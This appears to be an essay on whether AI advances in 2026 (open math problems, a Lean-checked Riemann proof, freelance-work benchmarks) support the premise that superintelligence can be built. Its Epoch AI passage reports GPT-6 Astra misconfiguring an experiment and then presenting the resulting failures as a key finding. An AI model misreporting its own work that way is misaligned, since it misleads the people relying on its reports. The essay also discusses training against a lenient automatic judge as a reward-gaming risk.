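In the summer of 2025 it was unclear whether language models could do such research. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out that the Olympiad problems that models solved that July were puzzles with known answers, so solving them didn't mean that AI would make important discoveries. A year later, AI had made such discoveries. In *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt wrote that AI systems, which three years earlier could not reliably add two numbers, were "autonomously resolving major open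 questions".

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, classify 63 percent as full solutions and another 27 percent as solutions to special cases. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on 9 percent of them and fully solved about 6 percent. These rates can't be judged like exam scores, because nobody had solved the problems before. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers, and 14 others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal in frontier mathematics.

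djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, looked at the problems that mathematicians discuss most, ranked by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months before December 2026. That is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a whole year was four.

A count like this can mislead if the person counting chooses the problems after seeing which ones AI has solved. Ranking problems by mentions reduces the risk. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reduced it further by using lists that mathematicians had drawn up beforehand, such as Hilbert's. It concluded in August that AI had probably sped up mathematics but that the gain was hard to measure. OpenAI's large release and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came later.

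Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's release the share was 21 percent. These figures are evidence against the suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which a computer could come across by trying enormous numbers of cases.

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November as Lean code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

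The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirming that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. Two of the checking programs they used have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Leaked answers or lenient marking can produce a high benchmark score, but neither could have produced this proof.

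Alpöge guided Claude for months, so the proof is weak evidence of what the model can do alone. OpenAI's results are better evidence, because most took only one prompt each. They were also fairly cheap. Leech and colleagues report an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result, which they very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. An AI of human ability might solve open problems if thousands of copies worked on each one for months, but OpenAI's results took far less computing than that.

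In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, though he expects the ideas in them to have some eventually. His point matters less for the feasibility premise than for Carlsmith's argument, which is about abilities that bring real power.

### Ordinary professional work

Bostrom's definition covers practically every field, and mathematics is unusual because a computer can check the answers. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on a much wider range of work, using real freelance projects such as floor plans, animated advertisements, audio and web applications. Human evaluators compare each result with the work a paid professional delivered.

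When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent did at least as well as the professional on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent each for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

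Some of the rise comes from better software around the models. For example, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that criticises each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revises it. But the best score rose about sixteenfold in little more than a year, and much of the work is hard for a program to mark. That is difficult to reconcile with the idea that language models improve only at mathematics and code.

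Some of the models' failures were strange. Asked for pictures of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model and faked the finished picture with an image generator. Projects that took people longer were no harder for the models. They could not yet transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some coding work that would take a person hours.

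Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own work. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded them in October by the standards the group applies to its employees. The two leading models met 65 percent of the criteria on average. They were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that require judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it set their token limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

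*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported another round in November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

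This test may understate progress, because Epoch AI drops tasks that models have mastered. By October it had removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually got right on the first try. Other benchmarks can overstate what models do at work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, a set of realistic tasks from many occupations, while AI's effects on the economy remained muted.

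By late 2026, language models could do useful work in most fields that involve language. djbinder calls them superhuman at solving open mathematical problems, which seems fair, but they were still unreliable at open-ended professional work. They were broadly competent, but far from matching good professionals in every field and much further from superintelligence.

### Putting numbers on the argument

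A calculation can show how much this record should change somebody's mind and which assumptions matter most. The inputs below are invented.

Someone in 2020 might have considered three hypotheses about scaled learning, the approach behind language models: it would stop below general competence, stop at about human level, or surpass people in every field. The table gives the prior probability of each hypothesis and how likely the two main results would be if it were true. The figures for open problems assume that models have reached broad competence. The last column gives the probability that people can build a superintelligence by any route.

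| Hypothesis about scaled learning | Prior | Broad competence | Solutions to long-open problems | Feasibility premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops below general competence | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.6 |
| Stops at human level | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Passes people in every field | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The premise keeps a probability of 0.6 even if scaled learning stops early, because another route might work. If scaled learning passes people in every field, the premise gets a probability of 1, on the assumption that it passes them by a wide margin. Before any evidence, the probability of the premise is

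0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.725, or about 0.73.

When models reach broad competence, we multiply each prior by the likelihood of that result. The new weights are 0.025, 0.125 and 0.125, which add up to 0.275. The probability of the premise becomes

(0.025 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.7 + 0.125 × 1) ÷ 0.275 ≈ 0.83.

When they solve long-open problems, we multiply again. The weights are now 0.00025, 0.0125 and 0.0625, which add up to 0.07525, and the probability becomes

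(0.00025 × 0.6 + 0.0125 × 0.7 + 0.0625 × 1) ÷ 0.07525 ≈ 0.95.

On these numbers, the two results together are about seven times as probable if the premise is true as if it is false. If broad competence had not appeared, the premise's probability would have fallen, but only from 0.73 to 0.69, because this person thought that people might still build a superintelligence in some other way.

The three hypotheses leave out an important possibility, that scaled learning passes people only where answers can be checked. Suppose we move half the prior of "passes people in every field" to this new hypothesis, so that each has 0.125. The new hypothesis makes both results just as likely as the old one does, but the premise has a probability of only 0.7 if the new hypothesis is true. The probability of the premise now rises from 0.69 to 0.76 after the first result and to 0.82 after the second. Together,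 the results are only about twice as probable if the premise is true as if it is false.

The support shrinks because the new hypothesis explains the mathematics just as well without guaranteeing a superintelligence. More theorems wouldn't help, since both hypotheses lead us to expect them. The next table shows what happens when we change other inputs.

| Inputs | At the start | After broad competence | After open problems |
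|---|---|---|---|
| The original three hypotheses | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Broad competence has a chance of 0.2, not 0.05, if scaled learning stops early | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| The premise has a probability of 0.2, not 0.6, if scaled learning stops early | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| "Passes people in every field" has a prior of 0.05, and "stops below general competence" has 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
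| Human-level AI has a 0.5 chance, not 0.1, of solving open problems | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| "Only where answers can be checked" takes half the prior of "passes people in every field" | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| The same, but the premise has a probability of 0.95, not 0.7, if that hypothesis is true | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The details of the early-stop hypothesis affect how far the premise's probability rises, but they hardly affect where it ends up, because the evidence has almost eliminated that hypothesis. Somebody who thought in 2020 that scaled learning was the only serious hope would have started at 0.53, and its success would have raised their probability much more.

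The chance that human-level AI would solve open problems matters a great deal. The low cost of OpenAI's results is a reason to keep the estimate low, because a human mathematician of ordinary talent couldn't settle such problems in an afternoon. But language models have read far more than any mathematician, which is a reason to raise it. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Perhaps ordinary insight can achieve a lot when combined with that much knowledge.

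The most important question is whether models will surpass people only where answers can be checked. Litt thinks AI is arguably still worse than mathematicians at building theories, asking questions and explaining, none of which a proof checker can evaluate. Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern in office work, where models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones.

The Center for AI Safety found one reason open-ended skills might be hard to train. It built an automatic judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it to agree, on average, with human evaluators of earlier models. But the judge gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9 percent, while human evaluators gave it 6.25 percent. If developers rewarded a model with such a judge's scores, they would partly be training it to produce work that the judge accepts but people would reject.

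The rise in the Remote Labor Index is some evidence that models can improve at work whose answers can't be checked. But it doesn't rule out the hypothesis that models surpass people only where answers can be checked, because they could approach professional standards elsewhere and then stop improving. If models produced clearly better work than the best architects or film-makers, that would be much stronger evidence against the hypothesis.

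The premise might also be very probable even if that hypothesis is true, because machines far better than people at mathematics and programming could help researchers find a method that works in the remaining fields. Someone who considers this almost certain would use the last row of the table and arrive at 0.93.

### Does human text set a ceiling?

As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model that predicts human writing perfectly will reproduce people's mistakes. This is the basis of one argument that more training should bring language models closer to human ability but never take them beyond it.

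Even a model trained only on text can do better than the people it learned from if they make different mistakes. Suppose many people answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and on each question 60 percent of them are right. The average person scores 60. A model that learned those proportions and always gave the more common answer would score 100. This method works only when most people are right, so it couldn't produce a proof that nobody had found.

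Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it. Yudkowsky gives the example of a list in which each line contains a large number followed by its two prime factors. The writer can choose two primes and multiply them, but a model has to factor the large number to predict the primes that follow. So the task of predicting human text includes problems that no human can solve, although a network may never learn to solve them either.

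Reinforcement learning is a stronger reply, because a valid proof earns a reward whether or not any person could have written it. Reinforcement can reward only answers that the model sometimes gives, so a defender of the ceiling might say that it only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do some of the time. But developers can repeat the process. Once the model gives those answers reliably, it may occasionally give better ones, which further training can reward.

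The results of 2026 refute the strongest version of the objection. No text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and nobody had solved the problems in OpenAI's release. Even if the models only combined published ideas, mathematicians do a great deal of that too, and a machine that can do it across a whole field already has an advantage over every individual.

Whoever or whatever judges a model's answers could still set a weaker limit on its ability. El Louadi (2025) remarks in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that people still define what counts as success even when models learn by playing against themselves. That alone doesn't limit ability, since people defined checkmate and computers play chess far better than people do.

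The limit is more serious when a person has to judge each answer, because training can't easily reward merits the judge fails to see. People can often recognise work they couldn't have produced, so this limit should be somewhat above human performance.

In engineering and the experimental sciences, people can test whether something works, such as a circuit, without relying on anyone's taste. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Building and testing a device takes longer and costs more than running a proof checker, which is a reason to expect slower progress in such fields, but not to expect progress to stop at human level.

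### Does the record count against the premise?

El Louadi also argues that the evidence counts against the premise. In November 2025, he wrote that no AI had shown sustained self-improvement in the sixty years since Good proposed it. He added that people had designed every major advance in the structure of language models since 2023, and that the models remained "narrow, statistically trained artefacts". He rejected the reply that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, and thought so long an absence should make people more skeptical.

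He is right that the absence counts for something, but it doesn't count for much. Suppose somebody gives the premise a probability of 70 percent. If it is true, they think there was a 20 percent chance of seeing runaway self-improvement by November 2025, and if it is false, no chance. Seeing none has a probability of 0.8 if the premise is true and 1 if it is false, so the premise falls to

(0.7 × 0.8) ÷ (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1) ≈ 65 percent.

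Even 20 percent is generous, because proponents such as Bostrom thought superintelligence would probably come later. The date Good predicted has passed, but the feasibility premise doesn't include a date.

El Louadi supported his case with two graphs. In one, he compares an "observed loss trajectory" with the sudden leap that he attributes to Good and Bostrom, and finds no leap. But he calculated the losses from the growth in training compute, using the scaling formula of Kaplan and colleagues, instead of plotting measured losses. When compute grows steadily, that formula gives a smooth line whatever the models actually did, so the graph could not have shown a leap and was not a severe test by Mayo's standard.

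The other graph shows spending on AI research rising from $52 billion to $250 billion a year, while the yearly gain on MMLU fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. MMLU is scored out of 100, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit, however much their developers spend.

Results from the following year weakened the claim that models were narrow. Fable 5.2 solved problems in physics, designed electronics and matched professionals on two-fifths of a varied set of freelance projects. El Louadi had also written that the gains from longer reasoning levelled off after two to four extra steps. But by Leech and colleagues' very rough estimate, OpenAI's model used between 1 million and 20 million tokens for each of its results in mathematics.

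His claim about self-improvement has held up better. OpenAI chose the problems for its model, and Alpöge guided Claude, so neither case involved a machine redesigning itself without people. But self-improvement mainly affects how fast superintelligence would follow human-level AI. People could build a superintelligence without self-improving machines if they kept making each generation better than the last.

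## The argument that the premise only accommodated language models

The success of language models supports the feasibility premise only if their failure would have counted against it. Critics doubt that it would have. They point out that the premise did not specify a route to superintelligence, that its best-known defenders expected a route other than language models, and that they took up language models only after the models had worked.

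Yudkowsky is the clearest example. In 2001 he wanted his team to work out a machine's first thought in detail before building the machinery for it. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which describes AI systems as "grown, not crafted". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) lists this among the book's main reasons for expecting danger. Yudkowsky had almost reversed his view of how people would build AI, but he still believed they would build a superintelligence.

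To his credit, he has been open about the mistake. In 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had not expected adding transformer layers to lead all the way to general AI, and that GPT-4 had already gone further than he thought the approach would. But his admission also confirms the critics' account of the order of events.

### The route as a free parameter

On Worrall's account, we can treat "people can build a superintelligence" as the core of a theory and the route to building it as a free parameter, like the wavelength of sodium light. Language models supply the parameter's value. Somebody who already accepts the core can learn from them which version of it to hold, but a doubter gains no reason to accept the core. Votsis, in *Objectivity in Confirmation*, quotes Worrall's reason for being so strict, which is that any core idea can be part of a theory with the right consequences,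 so having those consequences is not enough to make one core preferable to another.

The premise's age doesn't answer this argument, even though I. J. Good wrote about ultraintelligent machines in 1965, long before large language models existed. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), Worrall denies that the order in which theory and evidence arrive has any scientific significance of its own, and he would ask instead whether the core of the premise implied the evidence.

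The comparison with sodium light is inexact. A physicist who measures the fringes has found the wavelength, but nobody knows whether language models lead to a superintelligence, because nobody has built one. Sutton and LeCun would still give the parameter different values.

The wave theory also predicts fringes of some width whatever the wavelength, so seeing any fringes gives a doubter some evidence for the theory. Similarly, the feasibility premise implies that no barrier at conversation, translation, mathematical research or any other level below superintelligence stops every possible machine. The failure of Landgrebe and Smith's claim about conversation therefore supported the premise directly. Nobody had adjusted the premise to produce that result, and a real barrier at conversation would have made it false.

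This support is limited, because the core implies only that some machine could pass each point, not that anybody will build it or when. However long machines keep failing, a defender can say that the right one has not come along yet, so a disappointing decade for language models could not refute the premise. A mathematical proof or a physical limit could, and the intractability proof by van Rooij and colleagues was an attempt at something close to that.

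The philosopher Jarrett Leplin's definition of novelty separates these issues. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counts evidence as novel for a theory if we can reconstruct the reasoning behind the theory without citing the evidence, and if the theory predicts the evidence when no rival gives a good reason to expect it. Language models easily meet the first condition, because Good and Chalmers argued for superintelligence without them, but they don't meet the second. The premise did not predict fluent chatbots, and someone who thought machines would stop at about human level had just as much reason to expect such chatbots.

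It is slightly unfair to say the premise "accommodated" language models, because nobody had to change it when the models succeeded. The more accurate criticism is that the premise implied too little for their success to test it much.

Proponents can reply that the evidence supports their reasons for believing the premise, even if the premise itself implied very little. Barnes makes a similar argument in his theory of prediction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes. When people endorse a theory without relying on some piece of evidence, and the evidence then turns out as the theory implies, it supports the background beliefs that led them to endorse the theory. One of Chalmers's background beliefs was that evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too. Language models fit this belief well, since a simple training procedure gave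 them abilities that nobody had designed. But in 2000 Yudkowsky believed that building a mind would take a tremendous amount of deliberate design. If language models support anyone's reasons for accepting the premise, they support Chalmers's much more than Yudkowsky's.

### What proponents would have said if things had gone differently

We can test how much the premise ruled out by imagining other histories. Suppose that by 2026 computers were running copies of human brains, while language models still produced nonsense. Proponents would have had an excellent claim to foresight. According to the summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (Grace, 2014), the chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book that covers emulation said it would need detailed scanning, a way to turn the scans into a working model, and enough hardware to run it. The chapter suggested that steady progress could deliver all three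 by very roughly the middle of the century. No passage in the book describes language models nearly as well.

The success of brain emulation would have astonished many AI researchers. In the older survey that Bostrom helped to run, 46 percent of the respondents from conferences on artificial general intelligence chose emulation as one of the research approaches that might contribute most to human-level AI. Nobody in TOP100, the group of highly cited AI researchers, chose it. Its success would therefore have been strong evidence of whose judgement of the route to trust. The premise would have got at least as much credit for emulation as it now gets for language models.

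Suppose progress had stopped in 2019 with GPT-2, which often lost track of its subject after a few paragraphs. We can tell roughly what some proponents would have said from how Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, says he would interpret a later failure. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. If he is right, he argues, language models would be "the wrong algorithm class", and some other AI could still do the task because people can.

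If language models had stalled at GPT-2, that would have fit Byrnes's view, and it would not have troubled Yudkowsky, who never expected the approach to get as far as it did. Moravec, however, had attributed decades of slow progress in AI to a lack of computing power, and he expected cheap machines to match the brain in the 2020s. Those machines arrived roughly on time, so if AI had still remained at the level of GPT-2, he would have needed a new explanation.

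The last hypothetical case is that every kind of machine learning had failed for fifty years. Something a little like this did happen. Grace's introductory post for the same reading group, *Superintelligence Reading Group*, notes that people have predicted human-level AI since the 1940s and that the early predictions often set the date too soon. Neural networks were out of favour for much of that time, yet belief in the premise survived.

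Bostrom's own reasoning implies that a failure like this should have a cost. By Grace's summary, he argued that having several possible paths makes it likelier that people will get to superintelligence somehow. In that case, closing a path must make it less likely. Suppose there are five independent routes, each with a 30 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83 percent,

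and if learning fails and four are left, it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 percent. Somebody who spread their hopes evenly would lose only seven points. But suppose they gave learning a 60 percent chance and the other four routes 10 percent each. They would start at

1 − (0.4 × 0.9⁴) ≈ 74 percent

and end at 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. The researchers in TOP100, who gave emulation no votes, were presumably closer to this second position. The loss would be greater still if fifty years of failure suggested that all the routes faced the same obstacle.

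Proponents have rarely put a number on what a stall would have cost them, but those who gave dates committed themselves to something. Carlsmith's version of the premise required powerful AI to be feasible by 2070. He gave that about 65 percent, so he thought there was a 35 percent chance that time would prove it false. The AI experts surveyed in spring 2026 gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Treating those medians as one person's view, there is a 40 percent chance by 2050, 40 percent in the rest of the century and 20 percent after that or never. If 2050 passes without AGI, the chance of seeing it before 2100 drops from 80 percent to

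40 ÷ (40 + 20) ≈ 67 percent.

Byrnes expects superintelligence in "probably 5–25 years", though he adds that nobody really knows. When someone objected that AI might stall for thirty years, he agreed that there was no guarantee against it but called a guarantee "the wrong threshold", since people prepare for risks that may never happen. That is a sensible view of preparation, but it means that if AI did stall for thirty years, his dates would look wrong and he could still keep the premise.

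### Two apparent misses

Critics also cite two expectations that looked wrong once language models succeeded. Yudkowsky had said that computing power mattered much less than good algorithms, and many people had thought that a machine that mastered language would be a general AI. Some of the later explanations are much better than others, and Zahar's three senses of "ad hoc" help to sort them.

Yudkowsky's explanation for the heavy use of computing power was that researchers had not found a better program. If so, training an AI of a given ability should take much less computing power as researchers learn more. That has happened, and faster than Cotra assumed. But anybody who thinks that algorithms and hardware both matter would expect the same, so it gives little support to Yudkowsky's view in particular. His stronger claim was that a mind about as intelligent as a person's could run on a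 desktop computer from 2008. If nobody ever writes that program, a defender can keep blaming the programmers, and the explanation is then ad hoc₁.

Byrnes makes a similar, testable claim. He thinks language models lack what he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that their developers make up for this with enormous amounts of computing and engineering. Once somebody finds that core, he expects a single gaming graphics card to be enough to train human-level AI from scratch and run it. A card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second does about 3 × 10²¹ in a year, a hundredth of what it took to train GPT-3.

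Byrnes also expects that the new kind of AI will need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research to get from its first impressive results to superintelligence. By his account, the scenario *AI 2027* allows millions. These are bold predictions, and none has come true so far, so the explanation is ad hoc₂. It is not ad hoc₃, because proponents such as Yudkowsky had always said that insight mattered most. He says that he bases his estimate largely on his views about how the brain computes, so it is more a rival forecast than a repair.

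The change that is harder to reconcile with Yudkowsky's older programme is accepting that a large network, trained by a simple method, might become a superintelligence. In 2000 he had denied that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough. Relative to his plan at the time, the change is ad hoc₃. It has plenty of testable consequences, and many of them have come true, but Sutton, Amodei and others had already predicted them. The change is less abrupt because he had allowed for such a route in 2006, as a danger.

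Others shared Bostrom and Yudkowsky's expectation about language. Computer scientists used to call a problem "AI-complete" if solving it would amount to building a human-level AI. In *AI-Complete*, Alex_Altair and Costanza R credit the term to the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo, who modelled it on "NP-complete", a term for problems so closely related that a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. The Jargon File's *AI-complete* entry, which describes the state of things in 2003, gives the example of building a system that can understand and speak a language as well as a person. According to the entry, every attempt so far had failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" that language seemed to need.

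Alex_Altair and Costanza R also mention machine translation as a problem that people often put in this class. The expectation that it would require general AI was plainly wrong, because good machine translation arrived first. The reasoning behind that expectation was better, since people thought translation would require broad general knowledge, and language models, which translate very well, have it.

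It is harder to judge Bostrom's 2014 claim that adult-level understanding of language would be at most a very short step from general AI. A defender can say that language models don't really understand what they read. Without a test of understanding, this reply is ad hoc₁. It is also ad hoc₃, because Bostrom defined superintelligence by performance, and dismissing good performance as mere imitation is his opponents' argument.

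A defender could say instead that the step was short, since models went from GPT-4's fluent answers in 2023 to solving open mathematical problems in 2026. This clearly implies that general AI should follow soon. It hasn't yet, so the explanation is ad hoc₂, and it gets weaker with every additional year that "very short" has to cover.

One of Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took a better approach and conceded the point. He wrote that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good at language before it could match people at science in general, and that this had changed some of their views. He added that they had always expected a superintelligence to be good at predicting human text. That is probably true, but a superintelligence would be good at almost everything, so expecting this was not the same as predicting that AI would become good at language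 first.

The feasibility premise is not about computing power or language, so its proponents did not need any of these explanations to defend it. The explanations matter because people use the proponents' record to decide how far to trust their other claims.

### Whether a claim about the destination must name the road

The obvious reply to the critics is that one can predict an outcome without knowing how it will come about. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this by arguing that it is easy to see that physics allows some technology and to predict that somebody will eventually build it, but much harder to predict when or how.

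This is a fair point about prediction in general. Somebody in 1900 could have forecast that people would cross the Atlantic by air without saying whether they would use airships or aeroplanes. In 1919 an aeroplane and an airship both made the crossing without stopping, within a few weeks of each other. The forecast would have been a good one even though it didn't specify the type of aircraft.

But the crossing itself would have proved that forecast right. A longer airship flight over land in 1910 would have supported it only as far as airships were likely to manage the ocean. Language models are at that earlier stage. How much they support the premise depends on how likely they are to lead to a superintelligence, or to help people build one by some other means. A proponent who takes no position on how superintelligence will be built can't use the models' progress as evidence until somebody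 judges how likely that is.

The book compares its easy calls to physics. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes its remark that physicists often can't calculate which path something takes, but "we know where almost all paths lead". He objects that this implies the certainty of a natural law. He is right to object, because physicists have a reason for their confidence that forecasters of AI lack. Gas released in one half of a box soon fills the whole box, and we can calculate why. If there are only 100 molecules, the chance of finding them all in the left half at a given moment is

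(1/2)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁻³¹.

We know where almost all the paths lead because we can count them, but nobody can list the ways AI research might go, let alone count the ones that end in superintelligence.

Kraus lists the reasons Yudkowsky and Soares give for their forecast. The laws of physics don't require silicon minds to stay inferior to biological ones. AI systems might automate AI research and speed it up. Some AI companies openly plan to build superintelligence and could make a great deal of money from it. The companies' plans are newer than the premise and owe a lot to the success of language models, so this part of the case does depend on how AI developed.

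Yudkowsky and Soares also cite aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and rockets, which people once thought unattainable. These are good examples, but they were all chosen from things that people did build. Physics also allows fusion power. Engineers have worked on it since the 1950s, knowing from the Sun that fusion can happen, and still have not built a commercial power plant. They may do so soon, but the delay shows why the feasibility premise needs more than physical possibility.

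Another reply, which is correct, is that Bostrom named several routes in advance, so nobody can accuse him of adding one afterwards. According to Grace's summary, he even said that learning would probably be a central feature of human-level AI, a real commitment that has held up. But his list ranged from better software to better organisations, and it is hard to think of a route outside it, so he gets little credit when one of those routes does well.

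Byrnes's reply is the most interesting, because he accepts the premise while denying that language models will lead to superintelligence, however much their developers add to them. His main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as a learning algorithm repeated in about 100 million similar units. The instructions for a brain have to fit into a fairly small genome, and humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets without any change to the brain's basic design. He infers that there is a powerful and fairly simple learning method that nobody has found yet.

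Byrnes answers the objection that somebody would have found it by now by pointing out that good ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, can be overlooked for a long time. His other example was the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. He argued that a problem can go unsolved for years and still have an elegant solution. That example is weaker now, because Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026. Claude is the kind of system that Byrnes expects to be superseded, and the proof, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified, is enormously long. The first solution was therefore not an elegant one, though a shorter proof may exist and one example doesn't settle the matter.

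### What the replies cost

These replies protect the premise from the failure of any particular route. They also limit how much credit it can take when a route succeeds, and a simple rule of probability shows by how much. Before we know whether language models will succeed or stall, our confidence in the premise has to be the average of what it would be in each case, weighted by how likely the cases are:

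P(premise) = P(success) × P(premise | success) + P(stall) × P(premise | stall).

Suppose that in 2019 a proponent thought the premise was 90 percent likely to be true and gave language models a 20 percent chance of getting as far as they have. The table shows how much the models' success could raise the proponent's confidence in the premise, depending on how much a stall would have lowered it.

| Confidence after a stall | Confidence after success |
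|---|---|
| 90% | 90% |
| 89.5% | 92% |
| 88% | 98% |

A proponent whose confidence that superintelligence can be built would have survived a stall in language models unchanged can't consistently treat their success as support. But because the success was unlikely, it can raise a proponent's confidence by more than a stall would have lowered it. Yudkowsky can therefore claim some support from a development he didn't expect, provided he admits that a stall would have made him slightly less sure.

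Byrnes avoids this inconsistency because he relies on the brain, not language models, to argue that superintelligence is possible. He also expects people to find out fairly soon whether he is wrong about language models. If one founds that billion-dollar company, he will have been badly wrong about the route to superintelligence, and the premise will be more probable than ever. If none ever does, he will keep the premise and look for another kind of system. His confidence in the premise is coherent, but other people can't add it to the evidence from language models as if the two pointed the same way.

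### Picking out the prophets afterwards

Some people who held the premise might deserve a lot of credit, even if the premise itself deserves little. In a blog post named after the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson writes that he failed to see as far ahead as Yudkowsky and Soares, and that the least he can do is update. Others credit Moravec, or Shane Legg of DeepMind, with predicting dates for human-level AI that now look reasonable.

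Many people have made forecasts about AI, and we notice the successful ones once we know what happened. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence reports that the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. When most people underestimate something, the few who expected more look wise, whatever their reasons were.

Suppose that 200 people had published memorable forecasts about AI, and that somebody who was only guessing had a 1 percent chance of looking prescient in 2026. If they were all guessing, we should expect about two apparent prophets, and the chance of at least one would be

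1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent.

Suppose ten of the 200 understood where AI was going, and each had an even chance of forecasting it correctly. They would make about five correct forecasts and the other 190 people about two, so a successful forecaster would probably be someone who understood. If only two of the 200 understood, they would make about one correct forecast and the guessers would still make about two. We can't tell which situation we are in by studying only the successful forecasters, because we also have to know how many people tried.

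The same problem arises within one person's work, because a prolific writer can make both correct and incorrect predictions. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) notes that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The review fairly adds that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right. But anyone who counts his early interest in AI as foresight should also count the failed nanotechnology forecast.

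A forecaster's reasons help to separate understanding from luck. Moravec gave a date, but he also said that computing power was holding AI back, that learning would replace hand-coding, and that developers would train a system once and copy the result. Someone who had only guessed the decade would have been unlikely to get all three right. This is good evidence that he understood how AI would develop, though all three could be true even if machines never get much beyond human ability.

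Selection skews the skeptics' record in the opposite direction. People remember the skeptics who named a barrier shortly before a machine passed it, because their mistakes make good stories. Few people quote the ones who correctly said in 1970 or 1990 that human-level AI was not about to arrive.

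## Whether the credit extends to the rest of the risk argument

If the progress of language models makes it more likely that people can build a superintelligence, it supports only the first part of the risk argument. The rest holds that a superintelligence would probably bring catastrophe, and language models could improve for years without giving us any reason to believe that. Yet people easily conclude that those who were right that AI would become powerful are also right that it will kill us.

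### Tacking one claim onto another

Philosophers call this the problem of tacking, or irrelevant conjunction. The discovery of Neptune made it more probable that Newton was right about gravity. It also made it more probable that he was right about both gravity and alchemy, which he studied for years, even though the discovery was no evidence for alchemy. The combined claim became more probable only because the part about gravity did.

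Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, worked out how much such a combination gains. Let F be the feasibility premise and D the claim that a superintelligence would cause a catastrophe. Suppose the evidence is irrelevant to D in the sense that, if F is true, we would be equally likely to see it whether or not D is true. Then

gain for "F and D" = P(D | F) × gain for F.

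If progress in AI raises the probability of F from 0.7 to 0.9, and the probability of D given F stays at 0.3, the probability of both rises by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

| Claim | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| F: people can build a superintelligence | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| F and D: they can, and it would be catastrophic | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| F and not D: they can, and it would not be | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| D given F | 0.30 | 0.30 |

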